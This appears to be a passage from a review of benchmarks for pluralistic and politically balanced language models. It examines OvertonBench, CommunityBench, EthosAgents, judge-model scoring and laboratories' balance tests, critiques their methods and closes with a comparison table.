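Across seven models, judges in the earlier study of political slant tended to rate those that covered more viewpoints as more slanted (the correlation was −0.41, with higher slant scores meaning greater neutrality). With so few models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. The relationship is still plausible, since a bland, centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

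### What happens when a program takes over the ratings

To make the test cheaper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's rating. They gave it what the participant had written about the question and the participant's ratings of other models' replies. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. The researchers recommend using it to narrow down candidates before a human study, not to replace the study.

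*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used a judge model in this way to score newly trained systems, and reported that replies taking one side often scored higher than replies presenting several views. The scoring rule can produce this result even though the benchmark is meant to reward including many views. Suppose two groups disagree. A one-sided reply rated 5 by one group and 1 by the other covers one of the two viewpoints and scores 0.5. A balanced reply rated 3.8 by both groups covers neither viewpoint and scores zero.

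*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) uses people's written responses instead of asking for ratings. Its method, PLURALEVAL, breaks these responses into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. The researchers found that models covered fewer views once the user had revealed a belief. A balanced answer gets credit for each claim it includes, but the method can't measure whether the people who made those claims would recognize their views in the model's wording.

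### CommunityBench and preferences inferred from upvotes

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses online communities as groups. It contains 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities, covering December 2020 to September 2025. Each item has a post and, on average, four comments. Models have to pick the comment the community liked most, predict how the community's support was divided among the comments, write a comment in the community's style, or work out which community produced a pattern of votes.

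The benchmark covers far more communities than any other test here has groups, but it has fewer than two items per community. With so few items, its results can show how models compare across thousands of communities together, but not how well a model serves any one of them.

The judges were Reddit users voting for their own reasons, and nobody recruited them. Reddit publishes only the difference between a comment's upvotes and downvotes, so a score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. Lin and Wei estimated the missing counts from the share of upvotes on the whole post, and converted the estimated upvotes for the four comments into shares of support. This method can mistake attention for preference. If one comment has 300 upvotes and another has 100, the first gets three times the support, even if all 100 people who saw both liked them equally and the other 200 saw only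 the first. People can also vote in a public community without otherwise belonging to it.

Of 17 models, DeepSeek V3 was best at choosing the favorite comment. It was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. Models did worse in communities with fewer subscribers.

Lin and Wei judged the writing task by a majority vote of three language models: GPT-4o, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was also one of the models being evaluated and had written the descriptions of the communities. No community member judged the results.

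DeepSeek R1 finished far ahead in the writing task, but it chose a community's favorite comment correctly only 32% of the time, one of the lower results. When asked to predict the division of support, it named the right favorite less than 10% of the time, yet it had the lowest average distance from the estimated shares. Predictions close to an even split would explain the low distance, since they are never very far from any answer but give almost no information about what people prefer. R1 may write well, but these results give no reason to think it understands the communities better than its rivals do.

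### A win rate from two of the authors

*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a win rate can reveal about the people a model is supposed to serve. Its method, EthosAgents, invents six characters for each health question, such as a "public health steward" concerned with collective wellbeing. A language model writes a comment for each character, and the main model combines the comments into one reply.

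The researchers sampled 100 moral scenarios to check the quality of the replies. Two of the paper's authors served as annotators. They saw the new method's reply beside a rival's, with the names hidden, and chose the one that better reflected pluralistic values. GPT-4o compared the replies as a second opinion. The annotators and GPT-4o both clearly preferred the new method to the unmodified model.

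The authors' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.378, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they used "first", "second" and "tie" equally often, they gave the same answer about 59% of the time. Zhong and colleagues attribute the low figure to the difficulty of the task and note that earlier studies had similar results. That explanation is fair, but two people who often disagree are still weak evidence for a claim about populations. Hiding the names may not have helped much either, because someone who designed a method that combines six perspectives can probably recognize its output.

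More independent annotators would have made the result more reliable, but they would still have been judging whether a reply *looks* pluralistic. A patient from a religious minority might find that the same reply misstates the minority's view. The study's human judges included no patients, clinicians or members of the communities concerned, so the win rate can't show whether the replies represent those communities' views accurately.

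Besides the win rate, Zhong and colleagues used a program to measure how many relevant values each reply covered. Their method had the highest coverage for five of the seven models, raising it from 32% to 44% for one of them. For the other two, the unmodified model did better, with 39% against 30% for Gemma 7B and 27% against 21% for ChatGPT. On survey questions, their method came closer than its rivals to the distribution of human answers. These tests are better evidence than the win rate, and they show that the benefit depends on the model.

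### Laboratories' own tests

Laboratories have also used language models to grade political balance. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that made similar requests from opposing political positions. The main grader, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two replies to each pair. A month earlier, OpenAI published a test with about 500 prompts and used a version of its GPT-5 to grade the answers for several kinds of bias.

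Such tests are good at catching unequal treatment, for example when a model writes an essay for one side and refuses the other. A laboratory can run them cheaply on every new version. But neither score depends on whether conservatives or liberals accept the answers. Stray and colleagues measured that directly in an experiment where people on both sides rated their approval.

Meta similarly wanted Llama 4 to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". On one OvertonBench question about carbon emissions, Llama 4 Maverick represented only the minority that wanted to balance regulation against the economy, while o4-mini represented only the majority that favored regulation. One question can't establish a general pattern, but ratings from opinion groups can reveal this kind of omission.

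People have had a larger role when laboratories asked for public input on rules, though helping to write rules is different from judging the resulting model. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and used the results to consider changes to its written rules. The company decided which changes to adopt, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence but had no authority. Anthropic and its partners had earlier trained a model on rules that members of the public helped to write, a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that nobody had directly evaluated whether that method improved the representation of different viewpoints.

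### How often researchers evaluate subgroups

Wu and Bodhwani's survey, which covers work up to 14 October 2026, gives a rough idea of how common subgroup evaluation is. They sorted the 29 works that met their criteria into a grid by the kind of pluralism and the kind of population each one evaluated. Some works appear in more than one cell, so the grid has 38 entries. Of these, 14 concern subgroups, 17 countries or regions, and seven whole populations.

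The 14 entries come from 11 works, or 38% of the 29 in the grid and 16% of the 70 in the full collection. None of the 11 tests Overton pluralism, so the survey found no work that checks separately for each group whether a model covers the views of that group's members. OvertonBench counts as a test of a whole population, although it uses opinion groups to calculate its score.

Only one person coded each work in Wu and Bodhwani's count, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. They didn't check whether the subgroup samples were large enough, and they counted a study of one trait the same as a study of several combined. Their collection leaves out HUMAINE and CommunityBench, so it doesn't cover the whole field.

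An entry in the subgroup column doesn't mean that members of the group judged a model either. OpinionQA is listed because it compares models with survey answers. The study by Ali and colleagues is also listed, but GPT-4o-mini scored its trained models. Members of a group therefore probably judged the finished model in fewer than 11 works.

### The benchmarks compared

"Per group" in the table means the evidence available for one group, which may be much less than the total.

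| Benchmark | Who judged, and how they came to take part | Evidence per group | How verdicts became a result | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors who chose to vote; over 5 million votes | Unknown, because the votes have no voter profiles | Bradley–Terry with style control | By type of prompt, not type of voter |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 paid participants from Prolific in two countries | 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or five to seven per pair of models | Bradley–Terry with ties, partial pooling and census weights | Rankings for 22 strata |
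| OpinionQA | US survey respondents, who saw no model output | Depends on the survey | Distance between the model's answers and people's | 60 demographic groups |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey respondents in many countries, who saw no model output | Depends on the survey | Distance between the model's answers and people's | By country |
| OvertonBench | 1,208 paid US participants from Prolific | About ten people per viewpoint on each question | Share of viewpoints with an average rating of at least 4 | Coverage of opinion groups |
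| CommunityBench | Reddit users, through upvotes; three language models for the writing task | Fewer than two items per community | Accuracy and distance; majority vote and Bradley–Terry for writing | Accuracy by size of community |
| EthosAgents, win-rate test | Two of the authors, and GPT-4o separately | No groups | Win rate on 100 scenarios | None |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of political balance | Language models made by the same companies | No groups of human judges | Automated grades for balance or bias | None based on people's verdicts |
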